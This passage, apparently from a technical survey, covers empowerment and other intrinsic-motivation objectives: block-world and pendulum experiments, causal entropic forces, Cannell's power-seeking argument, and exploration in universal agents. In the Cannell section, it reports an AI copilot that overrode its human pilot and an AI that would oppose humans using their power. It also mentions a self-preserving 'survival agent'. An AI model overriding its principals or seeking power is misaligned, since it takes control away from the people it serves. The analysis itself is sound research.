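Suppose that cell 9, at the end of the corridor, contains a lamp with eight buttons, each of which sets a different colour. The buttons do nothing elsewhere, and the horizon is one step. An agent that senses only its position still prefers X, where its empowerment is 2.32 bits, to cell 9, where it is 1 bit. If the agent gains a sensor for the lamp's colour, it can distinguish nine outcomes in cell 9: the eight colours and the step back to cell 8. Its empowerment there rises to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, while X stays at 2.32, so it now prefers cell 9, although the building and the actions available to it have not changed.

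A designer can influence what an empowerment-maximising agent seeks by choosing its sensors. If empowerment is calculated from location sensors alone, the agent seeks freedom of movement. Philippe Capdepuy and colleagues (2007) gave simulated agents sensors for the density of other agents nearby and evolved them to maximise their own empowerment. The agents gathered into structured groups, because an agent surrounded by empty space had nothing to sense and one in a packed crowd couldn't move. With position sensors, the same objective would have given them a reason to keep out of each other's way.

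### Keeping a pendulum upright

In 2011 Tobias Jung, Daniel Polani and Peter Stone showed that an agent maximising empowerment swings a pendulum upright and keeps it from falling. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum in one go, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Engineers usually get a learning agent to do this by rewarding it for reaching the top, but this agent had no such reward. The researchers also applied the method to a double pendulum and to riding a simulated bicycle.

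The upright position attracts the agent because it is unstable. As Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, explain, a weak controller can produce a richer set of distinct futures from the top than from the bottom. A short calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. For small movements of a pendulum of length *l*, a brief push changes the angle a time *t* later in proportion to

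$$\frac{\sinh(\omega t)}{\omega}\ \text{at the top}, \qquad \frac{\sin(\omega t)}{\omega}\ \text{at the bottom}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/l}.$$

After half a second, the same push moves a one-metre pendulum about 2.3 times as far at the top as at the bottom. After a tenth of a second the difference is only 3%, so the agent's preference for the top depends on it looking far enough ahead.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) generalised this connection in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. They proved that, for weak actions, empowerment depends on how sensitively later states respond to those actions, which let them compute it efficiently. Their agent knew the equations of motion, could apply at most 1 newton-metre of torque and used a horizon of half a second. It swung a hanging pendulum to the top in about 13 seconds by applying full torque in alternating directions,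 then needed only tiny corrections to keep it there. It also balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a moving cart. The researchers did not run a reward-trained agent for comparison, but the paths resembled those of a controller with a reward designed for the upright position.

These results require a weak motor. In earlier pendulum experiments from 2012, Salge and colleagues gave the controller more power, and with some settings the pendulum stayed at the bottom. The reason lies in the formula for control in several directions at once. If the strength of the agent's influence in direction *i* is σᵢ and it spends power *P*ᵢ there, its empowerment is

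$$\max_{P_i} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma_i P_i),$$

where the *P*ᵢ add up to the available power *P*. Take one state with a single strong direction, σ = 9, and another with two weaker ones, σ = 3 each. At *P* = 1 the first state wins with 1.66 bits to 1.32, and at *P* = 10 the second wins with 4.00 to 3.25. In the pendulum, too, a strong motor can use both directions of control, and an agent that can reach every position from the bottom has little need to balance at the top.

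Tiomkin and colleagues call the horizon the essential free parameter of empowerment, but they also found that in a linear system with no memory, early control signals eventually stop affecting the final state. Extending the horizon beyond a certain length therefore adds almost nothing, and the system's dynamics determine that length.

### Rebuilding a world of blocks

An agent can gain options by changing its environment as well as by moving to a better place. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) tested this in a three-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft. The agent could move, pick up a neighbouring block of earth, place it elsewhere or destroy it. It knew exactly how the world worked and had a horizon of 15 steps.

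Twelve actions over 15 steps give about 15 quadrillion sequences, so the agent sampled 1,000 at random for each possible next state and counted the different locations they led to. It counted only its own location, so the measure favoured mobility by design. Sampling also favours places that are easy to reach. A sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding a location that one random sequence in 1,000 reaches, but less than a 10% chance if only one in 10,000 reaches it. Nearby threats therefore influence the agent more than distant ones.

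Three agents with different bodies each spent 1,000 turns in an identical world, three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lower five layers.

| Body | Typical behaviour | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|
| Can climb one block | Digs, then stacks the earth it removed | Staircases up and down |
| Cannot climb | Mostly stays put | Almost unchanged |
| Can fly | Digs down and destroys blocks | An open shaft, often with corner blocks left |

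The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each body would have in the others' worlds. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in its own world than in the others'. The agent that couldn't climb had less empowerment than the others even in the world it had built.

Two further experiments with the climbing agent added lava, which killed the agent on contact. A dead agent could not move, so its empowerment was zero, and the agent avoided lava without any penalty for dying. When a stream of lava cut it off from the larger part of the world, it took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It followed the one-step rule throughout and did not plan a bridge, since picking up the block raised its estimated options and placing the block raised them again.

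In the other lava world, the lava spread every five turns until it threatened to cover the ground. The agent ignored it at first, because losing a few distant cells hardly changed its empowerment estimate. Once the lava came close, the agent most often built a small island. Sometimes it dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The choice depended on randomness in the sampling. No agent died in about 50 trials. Salge and colleagues concede that a reward-trained agent with a large penalty for touching lava would presumably survive too, but point out that it would have no reason to then enlarge its cave.

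### Learning with sparse reward

In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) used an agent that had to learn a model of small grid worlds where the only external reward came from reaching a goal. The agent trained two predictors of its next observation, only one of which took its latest action as input. It then received an extra reward equal to how much better that predictor did than the other, which should be large where actions make a difference to what the agent observes.

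This reward is only loosely related to empowerment. It depends on the actions the agent actually takes, without a search for the best source distribution, and its link to mutual information rests on three approximations. The comparison included a standard learning algorithm without extra reward and a "curious" agent, whose extra reward was high for observations it found hard to compress. Each agent learned each task ten times. The table gives the average number of time steps before success, counting a run that never succeeded as ten million steps.

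| World | No extra reward | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Key and locked door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Corridor with a key and a ball | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

In the three rooms, the empowerment-inspired agent learned ten times faster than the standard agent, but only half as fast as the curious one. In the locked-door world, the agents did not differ significantly. In the corridor, the empowerment-inspired agent was significantly faster than both others, but its lead over the standard agent is doubtful because Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose their direction after looking at the training curves. A two-sided test would raise the p-value from 0.041 to about 0.08, above their threshold of 0.05. They describe the results as preliminary,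 and every agent was also learning from the external reward.

### Having options without using them

On the small map, an agent with a five-step horizon walks to cell 4 and never leaves. Staying keeps 13 cells within reach, while a step in either direction leaves at most 12. The agent values cell 4 for the places it could go from there, but it doesn't go to them because using an option usually means giving up others.

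In a more extreme case from the block world, the agent that can't climb doesn't dig, because it could never get back up. It moves around on nine cells at most, but its calculated empowerment includes the many more it could reach by digging. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return. The same problem occurs in the lava worlds, where a location that would kill the agent still counts as one of its options until it goes there. When the agent's island was only one block in size, it stood still for the rest of the experiment.

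A controller that keeps a pendulum upright by maximising empowerment has to keep making small corrections, because without them the pendulum falls and the controller has fewer options. In general, an agent that maximises empowerment acts when it can gain options or is in danger of losing some. Once its options are secure, whether it acts depends on incidental factors such as ties between actions, noise in its estimates and the instability of its surroundings.

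### Causal entropic forces and maximum occupancy

Two other proposals also derive behaviour from keeping future options open, but they measure different things. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed causal entropic forces in 2013. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes such a force as driving a system towards states with more available future paths, treating all those paths as equally probable. This increases the entropy of the system's future path. Wissner-Gross and Freer reported that the force made a range of simulated systems behave in apparently intelligent ways.

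Path entropy includes randomness that nobody controls. A room where a light flickers unpredictably offers many possible futures and so attracts a system that follows the causal entropic force. An agent that maximises empowerment gains nothing from the flicker, and it avoids the room if the flicker makes the effects of its own actions harder to observe.

Physicists objected soon after publication. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true". Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that in discrete time the force vanishes if the noise is the same everywhere. For example, if a particle receives a random push of −1, 0 or +1 at each step, with equal chances, its path over five steps has an entropy of 5 × log₂ 3 ≈ 7.9 bits, wherever it starts and whatever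 other forces act on it. No direction therefore increases the entropy. A wall changes this, because a push into the wall has the same result as no push, which lowers the entropy of that step from 1.58 to 0.92 bits. In continuous time, Kappen argued, path entropy requires a reference process, which the original paper doesn't specify.

Tiomkin and colleagues (2023) avoid part of the problem with a "kicked" version, in which the agent chooses one initial push and only the effects of that push count. It also balanced their pendulum, in about 10 seconds. Because this version leaves out uncontrolled randomness, its success supports the idea of sensitivity to actions more than the original force.

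The maximum occupancy principle comes from Rubén Moreno-Bote's group. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents maximise the variety of the actions and states along their own future path. With the weights α and β that *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes, one can write the objective as

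$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\big(\alpha\, H(A_t \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. Food and safety matter because a dead agent has no further paths to occupy. Under this principle, the agent seeks rewards so that it can keep moving, whereas exploration is usually explained as a way of finding rewards.

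Unlike empowerment, this objective depends on what the agent actually does. If moves into walls don't count as actions and the agent does not discount the future, the policy with the highest path entropy on the small map is a random walk that spends about 37% of its time at the crossing, 25% in the dead ends and most of the rest in the first cells of the corridor. It spends about 2% of its time in cell 4, where the five-step empowerment agent stays forever. These shares follow from the leading eigenvector of the map's adjacency matrix, with staying put counted as a link from each cell to itself.

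Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that their simulated agents "danced", played hide-and-seek and showed a basic form of altruism. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extended the principle to agents that can't fully observe their world and must act on beliefs about it. These agents alternated between seeking food and exploring the area between food sources, depending on their energy and beliefs. An agent with a fixed preference for the most empowered state would have less reason to leave one good food source for another.

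| | Empowerment | Causal entropic forces | Maximum occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What increases | Information that possible actions could carry about later observations | Entropy of the system's future path | Entropy of the agent's own actions and resulting states |
| Uncontrolled randomness | Never helps and often hurts | Helps | Helps if β is above zero |
| Predicted behaviour | Reach a state with many options and hold it | Drift towards states with more paths | Keep moving in varied ways while staying alive |

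### How universal the behaviour is

Empowerment is universal in the sense that the same formula applies to any agent with actions and observations. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the options that empowerment measures as those "available and visible to the organism", and every organism has some. The stronger claim that very different agents end up doing the same thing is false, taken literally. In the block world, agents with the same objective and starting conditions but different bodies left behind staircases, an open shaft and an untouched plain.

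All these agents avoid situations in which their actions make no difference. This is the most robust result, and it was largely predictable without experiments. Death and inescapable traps have zero empowerment, the minimum possible, for every horizon and choice of sensors. An agent with a correct model will therefore avoid them if it sees a better alternative one step ahead. In the lava world, rough estimates from 1,000 samples were good enough for this.

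The preference for unstable positions is more of a finding, because nobody had put it into the objective and later theory explains it. It still holds only for weak actuators and suitable horizons. Preferences among safe places depend most on the designer's choices, as the crossing, the middle of the corridor and the lamp at its end show. Most of the experiments used worlds where people already agree on what behaviour is sensible, and horizons short enough for empowerment to differ between states. None chose worlds, sensors and horizons at random to test how often sensible behaviour appears. Even Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction describes the evidence for the general hypotheses about empowerment as inconclusive.

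## Whether seeking empowerment makes an agent generally intelligent

An animal that makes a fatal mistake cannot learn from it, and natural selection works slowly on small populations. Klyubin and colleagues argued that evolution would go faster if every animal had a "local and universal utility function", and they proposed empowerment as that function. By "local" they meant that an animal can use the function without knowing the whole world or remembering an endless past.

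One of their models was the board game Othello. Strategy in the game improved when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, because a player with more moves does better on average. Mobility is easy to count, and players need it only because they cannot calculate from an early position to the end of the game.

Klyubin and colleagues put the idea more cautiously in their companion paper. They call seeking status, money and control "a good rule of thumb" for someone who doesn't know what to do, and their summary of the principle begins "everything else being equal". Read literally, that phrase makes empowerment a tie-breaker. An agent that uses empowerment only to choose between actions with equal expected reward loses no expected reward, but its competence then comes from its method of estimating rewards.

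Salge, Glackin and Polani later stated a bolder version, the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that empowerment can motivate an AI without any task, and that the resulting behaviour will help with a range of goals.

### Cannell's argument from long horizons

Jacob Cannell took the idea furthest in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means, such as money, knowledge and staying alive. If agents plan far enough ahead, he argues, the best plans for nearly all goals begin in the same way, and an agent that seeks empowerment will follow that shared beginning. In his formal version, an agent has an unknown utility function and a discount factor β. As β approaches 1, planning for power leads to the same course of action as planning for the true utility, at least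 for a wide class of utility functions. He also treats curiosity, social status and much of what people call fun as means to empowerment or forms of it.

Cannell's main interest is safety. He proposes that an AI should maximise the empowerment of humans, so that it would not have to learn human values in detail. He cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant in a grid world opened a door for another agent and then moved out of its way, without knowing that agent's goal. When the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel because the tunnel offered few options.

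The proposal depends on the claim about convergence, which can be tested on a simple savings problem. Suppose an agent's money grows by 5% a year, and the agent can spend all of it once, for a utility equal to the amount. Waiting another year multiplies the discounted utility by 1.05β. If β is below about 0.952, the agent should spend at once. If β is higher, waiting always looks better, and the agent saves exactly as a power-maximiser would. This is the convergence that Cannell describes, but an agent that waits forever never gets any utility. Now suppose that money becomes worthless after 30 years. A patient agent saves for 29 years, just as the power-maximiser does, but then gets all its utility by spending everything in the last year, while the power-maximiser goes on saving.

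Many of the replies to the essay made a similar point. Charlie Steiner compared changing goals to rivers that all run into one ocean and leave no trace of where they started. He wrote that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would oppose his using the power, because that might use it up. Cannell partly agreed, accepting that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people value, which he said was why the title contains the word "almost". He suggested that an AI could learn the short-term part from people directly.

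Another commenter cited an experiment with the video game LunarLander, in which an AI copilot received reward partly for the human pilot's empowerment. When that part had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Cannell replied that hovering maximises empowerment only over a short horizon, because a craft with limited fuel and a mission of several years would have to land. This reply works because his scenario gives the pilot more to do after landing. It doesn't help when pursuing the goal itself reduces the agent's options, as in the commenter's example of protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell answered that many apparent sacrifices exchange one kind of power for another, such as money for social standing. He agreed that some don't, and that his convergence claim fails for a person who wants to die.

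A third objection is that empowerment doesn't measure whether an agent can work out how to use its influence. Suppose an AI forces someone to sit in front of a box that encrypts their keystrokes, and the result decides the fate of the universe. Every keystroke matters, so the person's empowerment is enormous, but they have no idea which keys to press. Someone with unlimited computing power could work that out and get the universe they want, yet their empowerment, measured as channel capacity, would be the same.

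Cannell had raised a similar problem in the essay. Some sequence of keystrokes would give whoever typed it control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A literal calculation of channel capacity counts that money as within reach, although nobody could find the sequence. He suggests that a realistic agent should count only the actions it could come up with. To do that, it needs an estimate of its own problem-solving ability, and that ability is part of what empowerment was meant to produce.

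### What options are worth before the goal is known

Options are most useful to an agent that must choose its position before it learns its goal. Suppose the agent can reach *N* outcomes with certainty. When it learns its goal, each outcome turns out to have a value between 0 and 1, all values in that range being equally likely and the outcomes independent of one another. The agent then goes to the best one. The best value is below *x* only if all *N* values are, which has probability *x*ᴺ, so on average the best outcome is worth

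$$\int_0^1 (1-x^N)\,dx = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

| Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Average value of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

Under these assumptions, more empowerment is always better, and an agent that knows nothing about its future goal benefits from maximising it. But the gains shrink quickly, from 0.17 for the first bit to about 0.0005 for the eleventh. An agent that maximises empowerment values both bits equally, so it would give up as much to gain the eleventh as the first.

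The ranking also depends on goals treating all outcomes alike. Suppose one room has four outcomes and another has two. If values in the four-outcome room range only from 0 to 0.5, its best outcome is worth 0.4 on average, against 0.67 in the other room. The ranking reverses whenever the top of that range is below 5/6, or about 0.83. It also reverses if the four outcomes always have the same value, like four colours of a lamp for someone who only needs light to read by, because the best of them is then worth 0.5 on average.

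Unreliable actions can reverse the ranking even when goals treat all outcomes alike. Suppose an agent can aim at any of three outcomes but succeeds only 85% of the time, and otherwise ends up in one of the other two with equal chances. Its empowerment is about 0.83 bits, less than the 1 bit it would have with two reliable outcomes, but its average reward is higher, 0.69 against 0.67. This happens because errors reduce mutual information more than they reduce average reward.

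Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved general results of both kinds in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They use a version of empowerment in which the agent chooses among skills that can react to events, and the outcome is the state it occupies at a random later time. The world has finitely many states, and the rewards in those states are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. The agent learns the rewards and then picks its best skill. They proved that its average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the mutual information between skills and later states. If each reward's variance equals the number of states, the average reward is at least about a third of a unit per bit of mutual information.

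The theorem gives a minimum but does not rank states. Ji and colleagues show this with an example like the one above, in which two reliable destinations give more empowerment than three unreliable ones but a lower average reward. If rewards vary more in some states than in others, a state can offer arbitrarily high mutual information and still be almost useless for the goals that come up. The guarantee also fails in a continuous world, even for smooth rewards that favour no particular place. For example, an agent that can set a dial to 1,024 distinguishable positions within a millimetre has 10 bits of empowerment, but if the reward changes only gradually with the dial's position, all the settings are worth nearly the same. Ji and colleagues call their theorem a partial answer to the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which they say does not hold in general. Alexander Turner's measure of power avoids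 some of these mismatches by averaging over possible rewards directly.

### What skill learning guarantees

An agent can also prepare for an unknown goal by using skill discovery to practise before it receives any reward. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) examines what an agent gains from this practice if the training works perfectly.

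They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later times counting for less. In a world with three states, the shares are three numbers that add up to 1, so every policy corresponds to a point in a triangle. The achievable points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's expected reward is an average of the states' rewards weighted by these shares, and some corner always achieves the maximum. Conversely, every corner is best for some reward. An agent that had a skill at every corner could maximize any such reward by picking the right skill.

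Maximising mutual information doesn't produce that collection, because it places skills only at the corners farthest, in KL divergence, from the average of all the skills. Each skill is therefore the best policy for some reward, but there are too few of them. Barring coincidences in the distances, the number of different skills is at most the number of states, while the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. In one of the paper's examples, a world with three states, the method finds only two different skills, and allowing more produces duplicates.

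Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average of the skills' state distributions is the best starting point for an agent if an opponent then chooses the reward that makes its task hardest. This starting point gives the lowest worst-case loss, where the loss is the reward the agent misses compared with the best policy, plus the KL divergence between its new state distribution and its starting one.

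This guarantee assumes idealised learning, in which the agent can change its distribution over states directly, without first exploring to find out which actions would do so. The lowest possible worst-case cost, which equals the maximum mutual information, also rises as the agent gains control, because the policies it may need lie further from any single starting point.

### Two doors

All these guarantees concern an agent that eventually receives a goal and pursues it, which an agent that maximises only empowerment never does. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't return. One leads to a corridor with only one reachable state, which gives a reward of 1 per step. The other leads to a room with four reachable states, which each give 0.5 per step. A reward maximiser chooses the corridor, but an empowerment maximiser chooses the room because its empowerment is 2 bits there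 and zero in the corridor. It therefore receives half as much reward.

One defense of the room is that goals change. Suppose the rewards stay as they are for 10 steps, and then every state receives a new random reward between 0 and 1 for another 20 steps. The agent learns the new rewards at once and can go straight to the best state within reach.

| Choice | First 10 steps | Next 20 steps, on average | Total |
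|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Room, then the best of its four states | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Room, ignoring the new rewards | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The room is now the better choice, but a reward maximiser that expects the change will choose the room too. The empowerment maximiser, once there, has no reason to prefer the state with the highest reward. It gets 15, less than it would have received in the corridor. With different numbers it could do better than an agent that always took the corridor, but only by luck, because its objective doesn't refer to the rewards.

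### The score on Legg–Hutter intelligence

A single example can't settle the general question, because Legg–Hutter intelligence covers all computable environments, and control brings high reward in many of them. But each environment has a twin that is identical except that every reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*. If a maze rewards an agent for reaching its well-connected centre, the twin rewards the agent for staying away from the centre.

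Call a policy indifferent to reward if replacing every *r* in its history with 1 − *r* would not change what it does. Such a policy produces the same actions and observations in both twins. At every step its expected rewards in the two add up to 1, and with the discounted value that is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so do its total values:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} + V^{\pi}_{\bar{\mu}} = 1,$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the twin of μ. If the prior gives both twins the same weight, the policy averages exactly 0.5 over every pair. That is also the average of a policy that acts at random, which is indifferent to reward as well.

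In the twin of the two-door world, the corridor gives a reward of 0 and the room still gives 0.5. The entries in the table hold if each agent knows which of the two worlds it is in.

| Policy | Original | Twin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Maximise empowerment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always take the corridor | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Choose a door at random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

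An agent's empowerment doesn't depend on how high its reward is, whether or not its sensors include the reward. In universal AI the reward is part of the percept, so the agent might count control over its reward as empowerment. But mutual information depends only on which percepts the agent can tell apart, so renaming a reward of 0.2 as 0.8 leaves the number of bits unchanged. An empowerment maximiser would work as hard to be able to lower its reward as to be able to raise it. It therefore behaves identically in both twins, provided that its beliefs treat them alike and it doesn't use the reward to break ties.

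In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) proved a version of this result for rewards between −1 and 1, where the twin replaces each reward *r* with −*r*. If the reference machine gives twins equal complexity, every agent that ignores rewards has an intelligence of 0, and making an agent mistake rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards reverses the sign of its score. They also showed how to build such a machine from an ordinary one. Every program must begin with one of two equally long keywords, which determines whether the machine uses the rewards as written or reverses their sign.

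The standard Solomonoff prior doesn't guarantee this symmetry. Adding a fixed instruction that replaces *r* with 1 − *r* turns any program for an environment into a program for its twin. If that instruction takes *c* bits, the twins' complexities differ by at most *c*, and their weights by at most a factor of 2ᶜ. With *c* = 1, a reward-indifferent policy's weighted average over a pair must lie between 1/3 and 2/3. With *c* = 10, it can be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.999.

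Whether an empowerment maximiser scores above or below random action therefore depends on the reference machine. The maximiser scores above random if environments where control goes together with reward have shorter programs on that machine than their twins do, and below random if the twins have the shorter programs. The definition of Legg–Hutter intelligence gives no reason to choose either kind of machine.

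The original hypothesis about animals does not need symmetry, because it concerns the environments in which animals evolved. In those environments, an animal with no options is usually dead or nearly dead, and animals in a twin world that rewarded death would leave no descendants. Empowerment could be a good guide for nearly every species on Earth and still do no better than chance across all computable environments. To extend the hypothesis to artificial agents, its supporters would have to show that control and reward are correlated in the environments where those agents will work.

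## Universal agents driven by curiosity or control

Replacing AIXI's reward with another utility function *u* of the history leaves the Solomonoff prior and the updating as they are. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a whole family of such agents with one recursive formula. The value of taking action *a* after history *h* is

$$V(ha) = \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h,a)\Big[\,w\,u(hae) + \max_{a'} V(haea')\Big],$$

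where *w* is the weight of the time step at which the utility arrives. Choices of *u* other than reward produce agents with AIXI's beliefs and foresight but different aims.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent whose aim is knowledge. Orseau places it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" because it plans its actions but needs no teacher to reward them. Its utility is high when it observes something to which its mixture environment ξ assigned a low probability. Theorists call the version that uses surprise, −log₂ ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*), as its utility the entropy-seeking agent.

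In a deterministic world, an agent's surprise at an observation exactly measures how much it learns. In each world the agent considers possible, the observation is either certain or impossible, so the agent is surprised only when it can rule some worlds out. Suppose it considers eight worlds equally likely, and opening a door would reveal a red light in two of them and a green light in the other six. Red would carry log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of surprise and rule out six worlds. Green would carry 0.42 bits and rule out two.

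This link fails when observations are noisy. An agent that knows a coin is fair gets 1 bit of surprise from every toss but learns nothing. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau conceded that his 2011 agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

Orseau et al. (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved the problem with an agent they call KL-KSA, which maximises information gain. This is the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs after an observation from its beliefs before it:

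$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(hae)\,\log_2 \frac{w_\nu(hae)}{w_\nu(h)}.$$

Noise leaves the weights unchanged, so it adds nothing. Averaged over the possible observations, surprise splits into two parts:

$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{expected information gain} + \sum_\nu w_\nu H_\nu(E),$$

where $H_\nu(E)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew that ν was the true environment. The slot machine that pays on either 90% or 30% of pulls shows the split.

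| What the agent observes | Expected surprise (bits) | Part due to noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss of a coin it knows to be fair | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| First pull of the slot machine | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |
| Pull after one win and one loss | 0.999 | 0.758 | 0.241 |
| Test between two equally likely deterministic worlds | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

An entropy-seeking agent would rather watch the fair coin than pull the lever, whereas an agent that maximises information gain would pull the lever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two objectives coincide if all candidate environments are deterministic, because the noise term is then zero.

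AIXIjs, the software that Aslanides wrote to simulate universal agents, includes a grid world with one tile that produces random observations. The entropy-seeking agents get stuck watching that tile, while the information-seeking agent explores the rest of the grid.

Orseau et al. proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee. Like any Bayesian agent that initially gives the true environment some weight (a "grain of truth"), it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may stay wrong forever about the results of other actions.

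KL-KSA also avoids actions it expects to lead to an inescapable trap, where it would have nothing more to learn. Orseau stressed in the interview that this depends on defining the objective correctly. An agent whose only objective was to predict its future well might enter a trap on purpose, since nothing unpredictable happens there. He also pointed out that a knowledge-seeking agent has no conflict between exploring and exploiting, because exploring is its whole task.

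### Why AIXI can stop exploring

A reward-seeking agent does have that conflict, and theorists use two standards to judge how well it handles it. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its value approaches the best value achievable from wherever the agent has ended up. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, so the agent can keep making bad mistakes as long as they become ever rarer.

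Hutter conjectured that AIXI met the weak standard in all computable environments. As Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example. A button always gives a reward of 1/2. A lever gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the lever always giving 0, and 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to each possible starting step *i* = 0, 1, 2, …. Its discount factor is 0.9.

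At step 0 there is a 1/4 chance that the lever already gives a reward. Pulling it once, and returning to the button if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59, against 0.5 for the button alone, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose the agent pulls the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and its belief that the lever never pays rises to 102/103. Another pull is worth at most

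$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent goes back to the button, which tells it nothing about the lever, so its beliefs stay the same and it never pulls the lever again. If the lever starts to pay at step 101, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of time. The same sum shows that any failed pull after step 8 is the agent's last.

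The agent is acting correctly by its own standards, since another pull has a lower expected reward. An agent with an intrinsic objective may also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau consider a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 as long as its own program stays intact, and argue that it stops exploring in some environments. An agent that maximises empowerment would face a similar choice whenever an experiment might reduce its control.

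If an agent's history fully determines its actions, changing its prior or exploration schedule cannot fully solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

Their proof uses two environments. In the first, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy may still try "down" there occasionally, but after some step *T* it can no longer do so for long stretches, because each one would lower its value by a fixed amount. A long stretch is one that covers at least a quarter of the discounted future, which takes six steps at a discount factor of 0.95. The second environment is identical until *T*, after which a long enough run of "down" makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run, so it receives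 the same percepts in both environments, and its value in the second stays at or below 1/2. The best policy there has a value of at least 3/4.

Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no computable policy of this kind meets even the weak standard, because an environment can predict the policy's next action and reward only a different one. With geometric discounting, an uncomputable policy can meet the weak standard. But if the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, as with the discount 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), no policy can, because exploring far enough takes up too much of its lifetime.

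### BayesExp and Inq

The proof about deterministic policies does not apply to an agent that acts partly at random. If the agent explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, it explores less and less often but never stops. However, some discoveries require several exploratory actions in a row. The chance of six in a row starting at step *t* is about 1/*t*⁶, and these chances add up to a finite number, so such runs eventually stop occurring.

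Lattimore and Hutter's *Bayesian reinforcement learning with exploration* combines the Bayes-optimal policy with a separate exploring policy. The resulting agent, BayesExp, meets the weak standard. It normally maximises reward, but when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, it behaves like a knowledge-seeking agent for a period that depends on its discounting.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, meets the strong one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved this for all computable environments, including random ones, provided that the agent does not become ever more farsighted. At each step Inq considers expeditions of every length *m*, including those it could have begun up to *m* − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

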